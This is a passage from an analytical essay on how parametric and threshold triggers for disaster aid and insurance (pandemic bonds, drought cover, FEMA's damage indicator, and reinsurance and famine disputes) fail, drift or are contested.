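In January Vaz said the loan had sped up repairs in the worst-hit parishes, according to the Jamaica Observer's *US$150m loan allowed JPS to accelerate restoration* (2026). That is plausible, since more crews can repair more lines, but it is harder to say how much time the loan saved. JPS made its gloomy forecast while asking for money and an early licence extension (which the government refused), and Vaz had arranged the loan himself.

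### Pandemic insurance and Ebola

The World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility for the poorest countries in 2016, after the world had struggled to raise money quickly for the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It had two parts. A cash window held donors' money until a steering body decided to release it. An insurance window provided up to $425 million through catastrophe bonds and swaps, which are contracts that pass the same risk to insurers without a bond.

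The insurance had two classes. Class A, worth $275 million, covered influenza and a limited amount of coronavirus risk. Class B, worth $150 million, covered coronaviruses, Ebola and its relatives, and several other diseases. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the bank worked closely with WHO to choose the triggers, using historical data on each disease.

The first big test of the insurance was an Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. By late August 2019 the outbreak had caused almost 1,700 confirmed deaths, which Artemis described as far above the number the trigger required. But the trigger also required the disease to spread across borders and grow fast enough, and the outbreak had not met those conditions, so the insurance paid nothing.

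Michael Bennett of the World Bank, who later defended the Jamaican bond, told Reuters that the designers had meant the pandemic bonds for cross-border events, and that the bonds required a set number of confirmed cases or deaths "in more than one country". Artemis argued that designing one mechanism for diseases as different as influenza and Ebola is extremely difficult, and that a first attempt was likely to have some basis risk.

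The defence is reasonable as a justification of the contract's terms. Insurance that covered large outbreaks within a single country would have paid more often and cost donors more. But whether a disease has crossed a border is a much worse guide to need than the pressure in Jamaica's boxes. Lower pressure usually means more damage, while a Congolese clinic needs just as much money if the disease stays in Congo.

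Requiring Ebola to cross a border before the insurance pays also fits badly with the purpose of emergency aid. The course of an epidemic, unlike the pressure of a hurricane, depends partly on what health workers do. If they keep Ebola from crossing a border, the insurance doesn't pay, and if they fail, the money arrives after the best chance to contain the outbreak has passed. Congo still had no incentive to let Ebola spread, given the damage that would do.

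The facility's cash window, which relied on judgement, did better than its automatic part, which paid Congo nothing. The cash window provided $11.4 million for a smaller Ebola outbreak in Congo in 2018 and $50 million for the large one in 2019. The World Bank says the money moved within days of the steering body's approval.

### Pandemic insurance and COVID-19

COVID-19 certainly crossed borders. The insurance would pay for it once the outbreak met all of these conditions:

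| Condition | Level required |
|---|---|
| Cases | At least 250 |
| Deaths | At least 250 in countries that can borrow from the World Bank |
| Time | At least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak |
| Confirmation | More than 20% of cases confirmed |
| Spread | More than one country with at least 20 deaths |
| Growth | Total cases in borrowing countries growing exponentially |

Since all six conditions had to hold together, the slowest one set the pace. If *t*₁ is the date on which the outbreak first met the first condition, *t*₂ the date for the second, and so on, then

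trigger date ≥ max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*₆)

Adding a condition can delay or prevent a payment but never speed it up. Each condition may look sensible by itself. The 12-week wait, for example, presumably protected investors from paying for outbreaks that soon died out.

If the 12 weeks started when China reported the first cases at the end of December 2019, they ended in late March. The growth condition was first met on March 31. China's cases counted because it can borrow from the World Bank. Its outbreak had slowed sharply by then, which probably lowered the growth figure while infections were rising quickly elsewhere.

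The calculation then added more than two weeks, long enough for cases to quadruple in an outbreak that doubles every week. AIR Worldwide, which was also the calculation agent here, needed WHO data for two consecutive weeks to measure growth. It published its result three days after the second week ended, in a report dated April 16 that covered March 31 to April 13.

According to the World Bank, AIR reported on April 17 that COVID-19 had met every condition, 78 days after WHO declared an international emergency. On April 27 the steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. This was the maximum for a coronavirus, made up of all $150 million of Class B and 16.67% of Class A. All the money had reached the organisations carrying out the work by September 30.

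Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) called the facility slow and complicated because it released money only after an outbreak had caused a certain number of cases and deaths in several countries. The World Bank replied that the payment had come early for the countries it was meant to help. When COVID-19 met the conditions for payment, the poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases, 0.62% of the world's total.

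That reply has some merit, but reported cases depend on testing, and the poorest countries could do little of it. The facility's rules weaken the reply further. Countries could spend the money on responding to an outbreak but not on preparing for one, and a country with no cases couldn't receive anything, even if its neighbour had many. If the money did come early, preparation would have been one of the best ways to use it.

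The World Bank also points out that donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the insurance paid out $195.84 million. These figures are evidence against the charge that the facility merely enriched investors, but they are weak evidence that the insurance was a good buy. It would have paid out nothing without COVID-19, the worst pandemic in a century, which happened to fall within the three years of cover.

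A complete list exists of the outbreaks this facility formally monitored, which is not the case for most triggers. The World Bank issued notices for Lassa fever in Nigeria in 2018, the large Ebola outbreak in Congo, and COVID-19, and the insurance paid for one of the three. Three events are too few to give a useful failure rate, and the list leaves out any serious outbreak that never led to a notice.

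The World Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020 and closed the whole facility in April 2021. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms*, which uses the facility as a case study, finds that pandemic finance still has no established standards for building in triggers.

In 2026 Ebola broke out in both Congo and Uganda, the kind of cross-border event that the insurance was supposed to cover. The World Bank's *Ebola Outbreak Response* (2026) describes $243 million of support. That is more than the $150 million Class B could have paid, although the bank had already committed some of the $243 million to other work.

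### Malawi's drought cover

Malawi's drought insurance failed because of a mistake about maize. For the 2015–16 growing season, the government paid nearly $5 million for cover from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union agency with its own insurance company. ARC's model uses satellite rainfall data to estimate how well crops will grow and how many people a drought will affect. The insurer pays if the estimated number of people is high enough.

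Malawi declared a state of emergency in April 2016 after poor rains. Around 6.5 million people needed food aid, but the model estimated that the drought had affected only about 21,000, far too few to trigger a payout.

ARC investigated and found that the model was based on a slow-maturing type of maize, though many farmers had switched to faster-growing types. Maize is most vulnerable to drought around flowering, and faster-growing types flower earlier, so a dry spell that does little harm to one type can ruin the other. The model therefore misjudged the effect on the crop even though the satellites had measured the rain well enough.

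When ARC corrected the assumption, the model showed a much more severe drought. ARC announced a payment of about $8 million in November 2016, and Malawi received it in January 2017, nine months after declaring the emergency. By then the insurance had lost its main advantage of paying quickly.

The mistake was obvious because the two estimates differed by a factor of about 300. In a milder year, it could easily have gone unnoticed. If the model had estimated 3 million people and the other estimate had still been 6.5 million, Malawi might have received a smaller payment and never learned why.

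ARC could make an exception because it is a mutual insurer, owned by its member governments and donors, and it wanted African governments to keep buying its cover. Investors in a catastrophe bond have much less reason to be generous. You's advice to actuaries is to test how a trigger would behave across a range of plausible events, and to check its data sources, before the buyer commits. For Malawi, that would have meant asking farmers what they were planting.

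## Statistical studies of disaster declarations

US disaster declarations are well suited to statistical study of how reliably a threshold works, because presidents make dozens of them a year and FEMA has published its damage estimates since 2008. A few well-known payouts are too small a sample for this. Researchers have used the US records to study how inflation weakened FEMA's damage indicator and whether politics affects which states get help.

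### How the indicator became easier to meet

When FEMA chose $1 of damage per resident as its indicator in 1986, it thought a state could reasonably afford that much. The proposal drew on average income, which was $11,667 a person in 1983. But the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Disaster Assistance* (2012) found that FEMA officials could no longer explain how that income had led to the $1 figure.

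FEMA then left the indicator alone until 1999. Prices kept rising, so the same damage cost more to repair each year, while the amount a state needed to qualify stayed the same. If *N* is the indicator in dollars and *P* is the price level compared with 1986, then

real threshold = *N* ÷ *P*

In 1998 FEMA considered raising its indicator to $1.51 to make up for inflation since 1986. *P* was therefore about 1.51, and the real threshold had fallen to 66 cents in 1986 prices. A storm that did 70 cents of damage per resident at those prices would have fallen short in 1986, but in 1998 the same damage would have cost about $1.06 per resident, enough to qualify.

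Inflation lowered the real value of the threshold without any decision by FEMA, but FEMA did decide not to restore it. It dropped the proposed increase to $1.51 after hearing from state emergency managers, whose states would have found it harder to get aid. The annual inflation adjustments that began after 1999 started from $1, so they prevented further erosion but did not reverse the earlier loss. In 2012 the indicator was $1.35, or 65% of the $2.07 it would have reached if FEMA had adjusted it from the beginning. In 2026 it was $1.94, still 65% of the $2.99 that the FEMA Review Council proposed.

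Incomes grew faster than prices, so an indicator tied to average income would have reached $3.57 by 2011. Prices are the better guide for identifying disasters of a certain physical size. But the test in the Stafford Act is whether a disaster is more than a state can handle, which is a good reason to consider income too.

DHS OIG (2012), a report by the inspector general of FEMA's parent department, recommended updating the indicator. FEMA refused, saying that its indicators clearly determined how severe a disaster was and that retroactive changes would affect current disasters. The second objection wouldn't apply if FEMA raised the indicator only for future disasters. Any threshold fixed in dollars, including the $1 billion in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, will drift like this unless someone adjusts it.

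### Recalculating past declarations

To see how much the drift mattered, GAO compared the cost of each of 508 disasters declared from fiscal 2004 to 2011 with what the indicator would have been that year if FEMA had adjusted it since 1986. It repeated the comparison for a subset of 144 disasters whose accounts FEMA had settled. The council made a similar calculation for later years.

| Recalculation | Adjustment | Share of declarations falling short |
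|---|---|---|
| GAO, 508 declarations | Inflation | 25% |
| GAO, 508 declarations | Income | 44% |
| GAO, the 144 settled ones | Inflation | 31% |
| GAO, the 144 settled ones | Income | 49% |
| FEMA Review Council, 2012–2025 | Inflation | 29% |

The council's result is close to GAO's figures for inflation, as one would expect, because both correct for the same missing years.

Michigan Public quotes the council's estimate that the disasters below the higher indicator represented $1.5 billion over the whole period. The American Planning Association's *Here's How FEMA Could Change* (2026) gives the annual figures as about 16 declarations and $113 million of federal spending, which states and local governments would have had to cover themselves. At an average of about $7 million per declaration, the savings would be small next to FEMA's total disaster spending, even though more than a quarter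 of declarations would fall below the higher indicator.

These calculations assume that everyone would have behaved the same way under a higher indicator. But some governors might not have asked for help, some states might have set aside more money, and officials might have looked harder for damage. Because officials sometimes stop counting damage once they reach the indicator, GAO sensibly used FEMA's actual and projected spending instead of the initial damage estimates. An incomplete estimate would have made a disaster look less likely to meet the higher threshold than it was.

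The calculations are also a poor guide to aid unless presidents follow the indicator. Until recently they usually did. GAO found that 244 of 246 approved declarations from fiscal 2008 to 2011 had met it. The Congressional Research Service's *Preliminary Damage Assessments for Major Disasters* (2017) examined 410 approvals of Public Assistance and found only two below the indicator. One of the two was in Kansas, where damage fell short by a cent per resident. Another request that missed by a cent was unsuccessful. FEMA's own count found that a lower share of approvals met the indicator, perhaps because it includes declarations without a usable estimate of public damage.

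Meeting the indicator did not guarantee a declaration. The Congressional Research Service found 17 requests above it that presidents had denied. It also found two requests that failed despite FEMA's rule on recent disasters. Each combined the damage from two incidents. None of the incidents met the indicator alone, but one pair did together.

### Separating politics from need

According to the Cato Institute, Alaska, Nebraska and North Dakota got disaster aid in one round of decisions in 2025, while Vermont and Illinois did not. Only the first three had voted for President Trump. The decisions may reflect political favoritism, but the disasters may also have differed in severity. To separate these explanations, a study has to compare states with similar needs, and the main difficulty is measuring need without relying on FEMA.

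*The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments* (Garrett and Sobel, 2003) found that from 1991 to 1999, states politically important to the president had more disaster declarations, and states represented on the congressional committees overseeing FEMA received more money. Garrett and Sobel attributed nearly half of all disaster relief to politics rather than need. That estimate depends heavily on how well their models measured need, because relief for unmeasured need could be mistaken for political favouritism if that need was greater in the favoured states.

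A follow-up, *The Political Economy of FEMA*, covered the period between FEMA's move into the Department of Homeland Security in 2003 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Politically important states still had more declarations, but states represented on the committees no longer had an advantage. The reorganisation may have reduced Congress's influence, although two and a half years is a short time to detect such a change.

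Reeves (2011), in *Political Disaster*, counted declarations in each of the 50 states in each year from 1981 to 2004. For need, he used the number of catastrophes that Property Claim Services (PCS) had designated in the state and the insured losses from them. For political importance, he used the losing party's average share of the state's vote in the previous three presidential elections. A share near 50% means the state is competitive. His model for 1989 onwards has the form

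ln(expected declarations) = *a* + 0.04*C* + 0.13*D* + other factors

where *C* is the losing party's share in percent and *D* is the number of PCS catastrophes. The other factors include income, the governor's party, and a separate term for each state, so the model largely compares a state with itself at other times.

The expected number of declarations is 0.7 a year for the least competitive state in the data and 1.4 for the most competitive. Most states were much closer together than these two, and a typical difference in competitiveness (one standard deviation, or 4.2 points) raises the expected number by a little under a fifth.

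Insured losses are an imperfect measure of need because PCS leaves out most of the public property that Public Assistance repairs. In 91 cases, a state had a declaration in a year with no PCS catastrophe. Reeves found that dropping those cases didn't change his conclusions, but PCS could still understate the damage in other years.

Declarations were also more common in presidential election years. This may reflect politics, but it may also partly reflect hurricanes, because the period after 1988 contains only four such years, one with Hurricane Andrew and another with a run of destructive hurricanes. Reeves' controls for damage should remove some of the hurricanes' effect, but probably not all of it.

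Reeves found no effect of competitiveness before 1989. The Stafford Act, which had just given presidents more discretion, may explain the change, but Ronald Reagan had also just left office. Reeves acknowledges that he can't rule out other causes.

Reeves found no effect of the governor's party, and describes a 2007 study by Sylves and Búzás, covering 1953 to 2003, in which a state's partisanship made no significant difference to its chance of approval. These results don't necessarily contradict the findings above, because a president may care more about winning a close state than about rewarding a friendly governor. Sylves and Búzás also had no independent measure of damage, and favouritism may not show up in approval rates if governors who expect a refusal don't apply.

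Research on denials has produced findings similar to Reeves'. *Make it Burn* (2024) summarises a 2015 study by Gasper, who found that presidents were less likely to reject requests when damage was high. In election years, they approved requests from states with close races at lower levels of damage.

Averaging over all disasters may hide some of the effect. *Disastrous Discretion* (2025) uses hurricanes from 1965 to 2018, because politics can't determine where or when they strike. It found no political bias in declarations after very weak or very strong hurricanes, but after medium-strength ones, areas governed by the president's party received up to twice as many declarations. The study attributes 8.3% of overall relief spending to this bias. That is far below Garrett and Sobel's "nearly half", though the two studies cover different disasters and different kinds of political influence.

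### Bias before the president decides

Bias could enter during the damage assessment, before a request reaches the White House. Farkas and Kim (2025), in *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, tested for this using 133 floods since 2008. They estimated how badly each county had flooded with a computer model of river flow, based on rainfall and terrain, then checked whether FEMA's assessment had listed the county as needing public assistance.

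In February 2019, for example, the counties around four Tennessee cities had similar flooding. The assessment included the counties around Knoxville and Chattanooga, which had mostly voted for President Trump, and left out those around Memphis and Nashville, which had mostly voted against him. A single flood is weak evidence because the cities differ in other ways. Farkas and Kim compared each county with other counties in the same state during the same flood, and with itself in other floods. Comparing a county with itself works because its political position can reverse when a new president takes office, while its rivers and roads stay much the same.

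Let *M* be the president's margin of victory in a county, in percentage points, and *F* the severity of the flood, measured as the logarithm of the value of housing in the flooded areas. Each extra point of margin changes the chance of inclusion by

0.72 − 0.03*F* percentage points

For an average flood, *F* is 20.7, so the effect is about 0.1. A 39.5-point fall in the margin (one standard deviation) lowers the chance by about 4 percentage points, which is sizeable given an average chance of 22%. The effect shrinks as *F* rises and disappears in the most severe floods.

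Farkas and Kim also report a 37-point effect on whether a county eventually receives aid, but that figure omits the part of the formula that depends on *F*. For an average flood, their coefficients imply an effect of only a few points.

The county's support for the governor showed no similar pattern, which makes state politics a less likely explanation for the result. But the sample includes only floods that ended in a declaration, so it can't show how politics affected requests that failed or that governors never made.

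### Estimates just above the threshold

If officials exaggerated damage to reach the indicator, FEMA's records should contain unusually many estimates just above it and unusually few just below. A researcher could divide each estimate by the indicator for that year, then compare the number of results between 1 and 1.1 with the number between 0.9 and 1. No published study appears to have tested this formally.

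A cluster of estimates just above the indicator would be hard to interpret, because it could appear even if every reported dollar of damage was real. DHS OIG found that assessments often stop when they reach the indicator, which would leave many estimates just above it. Governors also hold back weak requests, because they can appeal a denial only once and because a denial reflects badly on them. If the early figures look too low, governors may have officials check for missed damage, but they have no such reason to check figures that are already high enough.

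Final costs would help distinguish early stopping from exaggeration. Suppose a state needs $5 million of damage to qualify and reports $5.1 million. If the final cost is $8 million, the assessors probably stopped early. If it is $3.5 million, they overestimated, but perhaps honestly. Governors are more likely to submit a request when an error pushes the estimate above the indicator than below it, so requests would include some overestimates even if no one exaggerated.

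The Congressional Research Service found that underestimates missed the eventual cost by more than overestimates did. This fits assessors stopping their counts early better than it fits widespread exaggeration, but the comparison covers estimates of all sizes, so a few exaggerated estimates near the indicator could easily go unnoticed.

### Discretion and intent

Political influence is easiest to find in moderately severe disasters, where a president could plausibly approve or refuse a declaration. Drift in the indicator may have created more of these cases by allowing smaller disasters to qualify. It also gave states a reason to keep the lower threshold, whether or not anyone had originally wanted it.

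The statistics can't show why a particular official made a decision. FEMA's recommendations to the president are confidential, so researchers can't see when a president overruled the agency. Reeves estimates that a declaration in an election year adds more than a percentage point to the president's vote in that state, which would give a president a strong motive. But competitive states could also receive more declarations because their governors ask more often or their members of Congress push harder.

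Farkas and Kim's results are further evidence that a president's personal intentions do not fully explain the bias. Much of the bias they found was already present in the damage assessments, which FEMA carries out with state and local officials. The bias was significantly smaller when a career civil servant rather than a political appointee oversaw the process. FEMA's staff may have anticipated what the president wanted without being instructed.

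## Disputes over triggers and manipulation of them

Lawsuits and criminal cases give better evidence of intent than statistics do, because courts can read emails and question witnesses under oath. But they are poor evidence of how often triggers go wrong, because most parties settle and reinsurers usually resolve disputes in private arbitration. Only 1.8% of civil cases in US federal courts went to a jury trial in 2002, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Reviewing Jury Verdicts in Two Mega-Insurance Cases* (2007). A dispute tends to reach a judge when it involves a lot of money and both sides have a decent chance of winning, so the famous cases come mostly from triggers that were unusually unclear.

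People dispute the wording of a trigger, the data that go into it, and the instruments that produce the data. Nearly all of them argue for the result that suits them, but this is different from gaming the trigger, which means secretly changing the result.

### One attack or two

In July 2001 the developer Larry Silverstein's company leased the World Trade Center for 99 years and bought about $3.5 billion of insurance on it per "occurrence". The loss on September 11 was far above that limit, so Silverstein could collect up to $7 billion if the two plane crashes counted as two occurrences, but only half that if they counted as one.

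The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *SR International Business Insurance v. World Trade Center Properties, LLC* (2006) explains that only one of the insurers had issued a final policy. The others had issued binders, which are short temporary contracts, and these did not define "occurrence". The courts therefore had to work out what each insurer had meant by the word, mainly by finding out which draft policy it had been negotiating from.

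Silverstein's broker had sent many of the insurers a draft that treated all losses from "one series of similar causes" as a single occurrence. In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003), Judge John Walker wrote that two hijacked planes crashing 16 minutes apart under one coordinated plan were, at the least, such a series. Insurers that had accepted the broker's draft therefore owed only one payment. Travelers had insisted on its own form, which did not define "occurrence". The court found the term ambiguous and left its meaning to a jury.

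It may seem odd that a broker would write a definition that cost its client so much. The broker had meant to help policyholders, who pay a deductible for each occurrence. Suppose the deductible is $1 million and the limit is $3.54 billion:

| Loss | Insurance pays if it is one occurrence | Insurance pays if it is two |
|---|---|---|
| Two related fires costing $3 million each | $5 million | $4 million |
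| Two related attacks costing $4 billion each | $3.54 billion | $7.08 billion |

Mercury General faced the same reversal after the Los Angeles fires.

A jury found that nine insurance companies and 20 syndicates at Lloyd's of London had agreed to the broker's draft. In a second trial, involving nine other insurers, the jury found two occurrences. Pasich (2005), in *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision*, put the second verdict's value to Silverstein at up to $1.1 billion. That was less than a third of the extra $3.5 billion he had sought. The appeals court upheld both verdicts, which entitled Silverstein to a total of about $4.6 billion, according to Claims Journal (2006).

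The dispute looks like honest disagreement. Before the attack, hardly anyone seems to have thought about the definition. The broker gave Travelers a list of more than 76 differences between their two forms, but the list didn't mention that one form lacked the definition. After the attack, each side openly argued for the reading that benefited it financially, and the court limited what they could change. Silverstein argued that the final policy, which Travelers issued on September 14, three days after the attack, should govern the claim, but the court applied the earlier binder.

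The last seven insurers settled for $2 billion in May 2007. JURIST's *World Trade Center insurance settlement reached* (2007) reports that Silverstein dropped a claim to $500 million in interest, and the insurers dropped their argument that they could delay payment until rebuilding finished in 2012. Silverstein had already collected $2.5 billion, according to WNYC's *One of the Biggest Insurance Disputes is Finally Settled* (2010).

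A definition in the binders would have prevented most of this dispute. OpenAI leaves "a single incident" about as undefined as Travelers left "occurrence". The broker's wording covers losses that share a cause even indirectly, so it would probably count a thousand thefts committed with the help of one AI model as one occurrence. A court might well not count them as "a single incident".

### Whether COVID-19 was a catastrophe

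The British government announced on March 18, 2020 that schools and nurseries would have to close. Covéa and Markel, which had insured many nurseries against lost business, paid out more than £100 million between them, according to Fenchurch Law's *Covid “Catastrophe” Triggers BI Reinsurance*. Both claimed on reinsurance that covered losses from "one catastrophe", but both reinsurers refused to pay.

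Each case went first to a private arbitration panel, and the panels disagreed about what the catastrophe had been. Covéa's panel decided it was the outbreak in Britain up to March 18. It did not treat the closure order as a catastrophe by itself, because the order was a rational measure taken in the public interest. Markel's panel accepted the order as the catastrophe, "as necessitated by the pandemic".

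The reinsurers appealed to the High Court in London. They argued that a catastrophe has to be sudden and violent, has to be capable of causing physical damage, and has to have a unity of time and place. Mr Justice Foxton rejected all three requirements in 2024. The contracts themselves allowed up to 504 hours for a flood, which can build up slowly, and they covered events "of whatsoever nature". CMS's *High Court rules in favour of reinsureds*, by the law firm that acted for Markel, lists what Foxton required instead:

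- The catastrophe must be able to cause the individual losses directly.
- It must be a coherent and identifiable happening, with a catastrophic character that doesn't depend on how much money people lost.
- It must be possible to say roughly when it began and ended, even if the exact dates are arguable.
- It must bring a large change for the worse.

Foxton doubted that anyone could write a definition to fit every situation, and offered his test only for contracts like the two before him. PCS's rule, by contrast, starts with a forecast of insured losses. Under Foxton's test, large losses are not enough. A slow rise in thefts over several years might cost insurers billions and still not qualify, because it would be a state of affairs with no clear beginning.

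The reinsurers also argued that a closed nursery loses money day by day, so only one week of losses could count under the 168-hour limit in the hours clause. Foxton held that each nursery's whole loss occurred when it lost the use of its premises.

This point decided whether Covéa could recover anything from its reinsurers. Casemine's *Unipolsai Assicurazioni Spa v Covéa Insurance Plc* gives Covéa's losses as about £69.3 million, and the reinsurance applied only to losses above £10 million. If the losses built up evenly over the roughly 15 weeks that the nurseries were closed, each week accounted for less than £5 million, and Covéa would have recovered nothing if only one week's losses had counted. On Foxton's reading, the losses exceeded the threshold by about £59.3 million.

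The reinsurers' reading was plausible enough that Markel's panel had adopted it, reasoning that people naturally think of business interruption as happening day by day. As in the World Trade Center case, competent people disagreed in good faith about what the same words meant.

Markel's dispute settled before the next appeal. In Covéa's dispute, the Court of Appeal ruled against the reinsurer in September 2024. Covéa's barristers, at 7KBW, report that the court found the outbreak was plainly a catastrophe. 4 Pump Court's *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance* (2024), from the reinsurer's side, stresses that the arbitrators were entitled to reach their judgment and that the court could overturn it only for an error of law. If so, another panel could perhaps lawfully decide the other way on similar facts. The law firm HFW also expects the meaning of "catastrophe" to depend on the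 facts and wording of each case.

### Two pages added to a storm report

Mariah Re, a $100 million catastrophe bond that protected the insurer American Family against severe storms, had a weighted industry-loss trigger. PCS estimated the insured losses in each state, and AIR Worldwide, the calculation agent, multiplied each state's loss by a payout factor and added up the results. The factor was higher if PCS's bulletin on the storm named any place in a metropolitan county.

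This rule created a jump in the formula. If the higher factor were twice the lower one, naming a single suburb would raise the index as much as doubling the damage across the whole state.

A storm crossed the Midwest in early April 2011. PCS's first bulletin, on April 5, included Kansas but named no towns there. On November 2 PCS published its final estimate, which put the loss at $710 million in Kansas and $1.355 billion in total. The next day it added two pages to the April bulletin, describing the damage in Kansas and listing places such as Leavenworth and Overland Park, a large suburb of Kansas City. AIR then applied the higher factor to all $710 million, and investors lost the entire $100 million. According to the complaint that followed, they would have lost less without the two added pages.

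The company that issued the bond, by then in liquidation, sued American Family, PCS and AIR in 2013. It alleged that the revised bulletin was falsified and backdated, and that PCS had not sent subscribers its usual email about the change. Judge Richard Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed every claim in *Mariah Re Ltd. v. American Family Mutual Insurance Co* (2014). An appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Mariah Re Ltd. Ex Rel. Varga v. American Family Mutual Insurance* (2015).

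Sullivan decided the case almost entirely from the contracts. They required AIR to use the latest PCS bulletins available five business days before its report, and barred it from checking PCS's loss figures independently. They gave PCS sole discretion to decide which areas a catastrophe had affected, and required it to make reasonable efforts to correct omissions it discovered.

The investors' best argument was that PCS had added its two pages on November 3, and AIR could not take account of any change in the insured loss after November 2. But the contract applied this cut-off only to the total loss, which stayed at $1.355 billion. The new pages changed only how much of that total counted as metropolitan. Sullivan thought the investors could have negotiated a stricter rule, and accused them of turning a lost bet into a "game of 'gotcha'".

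Sullivan ruled before any trial, so the case never established why PCS added the pages when it did. An innocent explanation is plausible, since PCS and AIR had no financial stake in the storm, and the final calculation depended on metropolitan damage and so required data on where the damage was. But Verisk owned both companies, so they were less independent of each other than unrelated firms would have been.

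Naming PCS in the contract made the case easy to decide but did not make PCS's bulletin more accurate. It also left investors exposed to any change PCS had discretion to make. A cut-off date for every input to the formula would have protected them, though such a date can also lock in a mistake.

### Cake pans over rain gauges

Ranchers in the United States can buy a subsidised parametric policy against drought. The government divides the land into squares 17 miles across, each with at least four weather stations. A rancher picks two months that matter for the grass and a level such as 80% of average rainfall. If the stations record less rain than that in those months, the policy pays, even if the grass grows well (Colorado Sun, 2024).

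The premium might be $200 for each $2,000 of possible payout, and the government pays about half. A rancher who could guarantee a dry reading would therefore pay about $100 to collect $2,000.

Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, who ranched near Springfield, Colorado, tampered with rain gauges to collect insurance payments. *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado, says that between July 2016 and June 2017 they and their helpers covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires and tipped over the buckets that collected rain. Jagers' son put a cake pan over the gauge in Springfield. By the end of June 2017 the group had received about $3 million.

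Weather staff had already noticed that winter that storm clouds were passing over gauges that recorded no rain, and technicians had filed more than a dozen repair reports about plugs, pans and cut wires. Jennifer Stark, who ran the regional weather office, said it hadn't occurred to her staff that people were responsible. Investigators at the Department of Agriculture had separately become suspicious of the insurance claims. When they visited Stark's office in early 2017, the gauge problems and the suspicious claims made sense together.

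The criminal and civil cases were not resolved until 2024. Esch and Jagers pleaded guilty, agreed to pay $6.6 million, and served two and six months respectively. A former farmhand had become a whistleblower after trying to blackmail them, and his estate received about $500,000. He said the tampering had gone on since at least 2010. He wasn't a reliable witness and stood to gain from a bigger case, but if he was right, it went undetected for at least six years. Prosecutors looked into earlier years but were limited by the time allowed for bringing charges.

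This was clearly manipulation, and it seems to be rare. Stark had never seen another case in 31 years. Using a sample of policies, the Department of Agriculture estimated $289 million in crop insurance overpayments for 2022 and found no fraud among the errors. That finding is limited evidence that manipulation is rare, because a claim based on a false rainfall record would probably look correct on paper.

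Fraud in ordinary crop insurance more often involves the crop. Tobacco growers in North Carolina hid part of their harvest and claimed that it had failed. A couple who grew tomatoes threw ice cubes into their fields and photographed the result as hail damage, as part of a scheme that collected $9 million. These tricks don't work on a rainfall policy, since nobody inspects the crop, but a dishonest rancher has a reason to tamper with the rain gauge. Doherty and Mahul argue for parametric triggers on the assumption that the insured party can't change the measurement. That assumption holds for Jamaica, which can't alter the pressure inside a hurricane, but it fails in Springfield, where anyone can change the recorded rainfall by covering the gauge with a cake pan.

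### The malnutrition cut-off in Gaza

Disputes over public declarations are harder to settle because there is usually no contract or court. On August 22, 2025, the IPC's Famine Review Committee found famine in Gaza City and the surrounding area. Reuters (2025) reported that the IPC said the famine affected 514,000 people and that the number would reach 641,000 by the end of September. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) called the famine "entirely man-made" and urged an immediate response. Five days after the finding, Israel asked the IPC to retract it.

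The most technical part of the dispute was about how to measure malnutrition. Surveyors in Gaza had measured children's upper arms, so the IPC applied its 15% cut-off instead of the usual 30% by weight for height. Arm measurements usually identify fewer children, so a lower cut-off makes sense. How much lower depends on a ratio, *r*, between the malnutrition rates that the two methods find in the same population:

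equivalent arm cut-off = 30% ÷ *r*

COGAT, the Israeli military body that oversees aid to Gaza, and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) published detailed objections in September. In a summary, Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) argued that the IPC relied on a ratio of about 1.9, but that the true figure for the Middle East was about 1.3. A ratio of 1.9 gives a cut-off of about 16%, close to the IPC's 15%, while a ratio of 1.3 gives about 23%. An area where 18% of children were malnourished by arm measurement would therefore meet the IPC's cut-off but not Israel's.

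Israel also said that six times as many cases in the IPC's own data met the 15% threshold for famine as met the 30% threshold. If so, the objection is fair, because two equivalent tests should be about equally hard to meet.

Some critics also accused the IPC of quietly lowering its threshold for Gaza. The IPC replied, in a statement quoted by The Jewish Chronicle, that it had applied established standards from its technical manual. The IPC had added the arm measurement to a public fact sheet after journalists asked about it, which probably increased suspicion. Alex de Waal, a famine expert who heads the World Peace Foundation, told BBC News that the thresholds had not changed and that using arm measurements was standard when fuller data were missing.

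The IPC's case that it did not change its rules is more convincing than Israel's case that it did. The IPC also pointed to earlier uses of the measure in Sudan and South Sudan, according to Israel National News. But those precedents don't show that 15% is the right equivalent in Gaza, because the relationship between the two measures depends on people's typical build, which varies by region. Israel's objection on that point is reasonable. A weight-for-height survey in Gaza could have settled it, and de Waal said that the IPC had been asking Israel to allow better surveys since December 2023.

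Israel made two further objections in a letter, also described by Israel National News. It said the committee had used only part of the data for July, which made malnutrition appear to rise sharply, and had then used that rise to infer more than 30 times as many deaths as were reported. Reported deaths are a weak check in a war because many deaths go unrecorded. But the objection does identify a real problem with the evidence, because if analysts estimate deaths partly from malnutrition, a mistake in the malnutrition data can affect both tests.

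Each side accused the other of acting in bad faith. As a party to the war, Israel had an obvious interest in the answer, but that doesn't make its arithmetic wrong. The IPC's Famine Review Committee provided a check that most agencies lack, yet Israel rejected the committee's judgment along with the finding. Four months after its August analysis, the committee was still responding to claims about it in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025).

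### Vaccine contracts and the 2009 influenza pandemic

WHO had faced a similar accusation in 2009. That June it raised its influenza alert to phase 6, the highest level, because the new H1N1 virus was spreading through communities in more than one region of the world. The phases measured only how far a virus had spread, not how many people it killed. Several European governments had signed contracts in earlier years committing them to buy vaccine once WHO declared a pandemic, so the decision was worth a great deal to the manufacturers.

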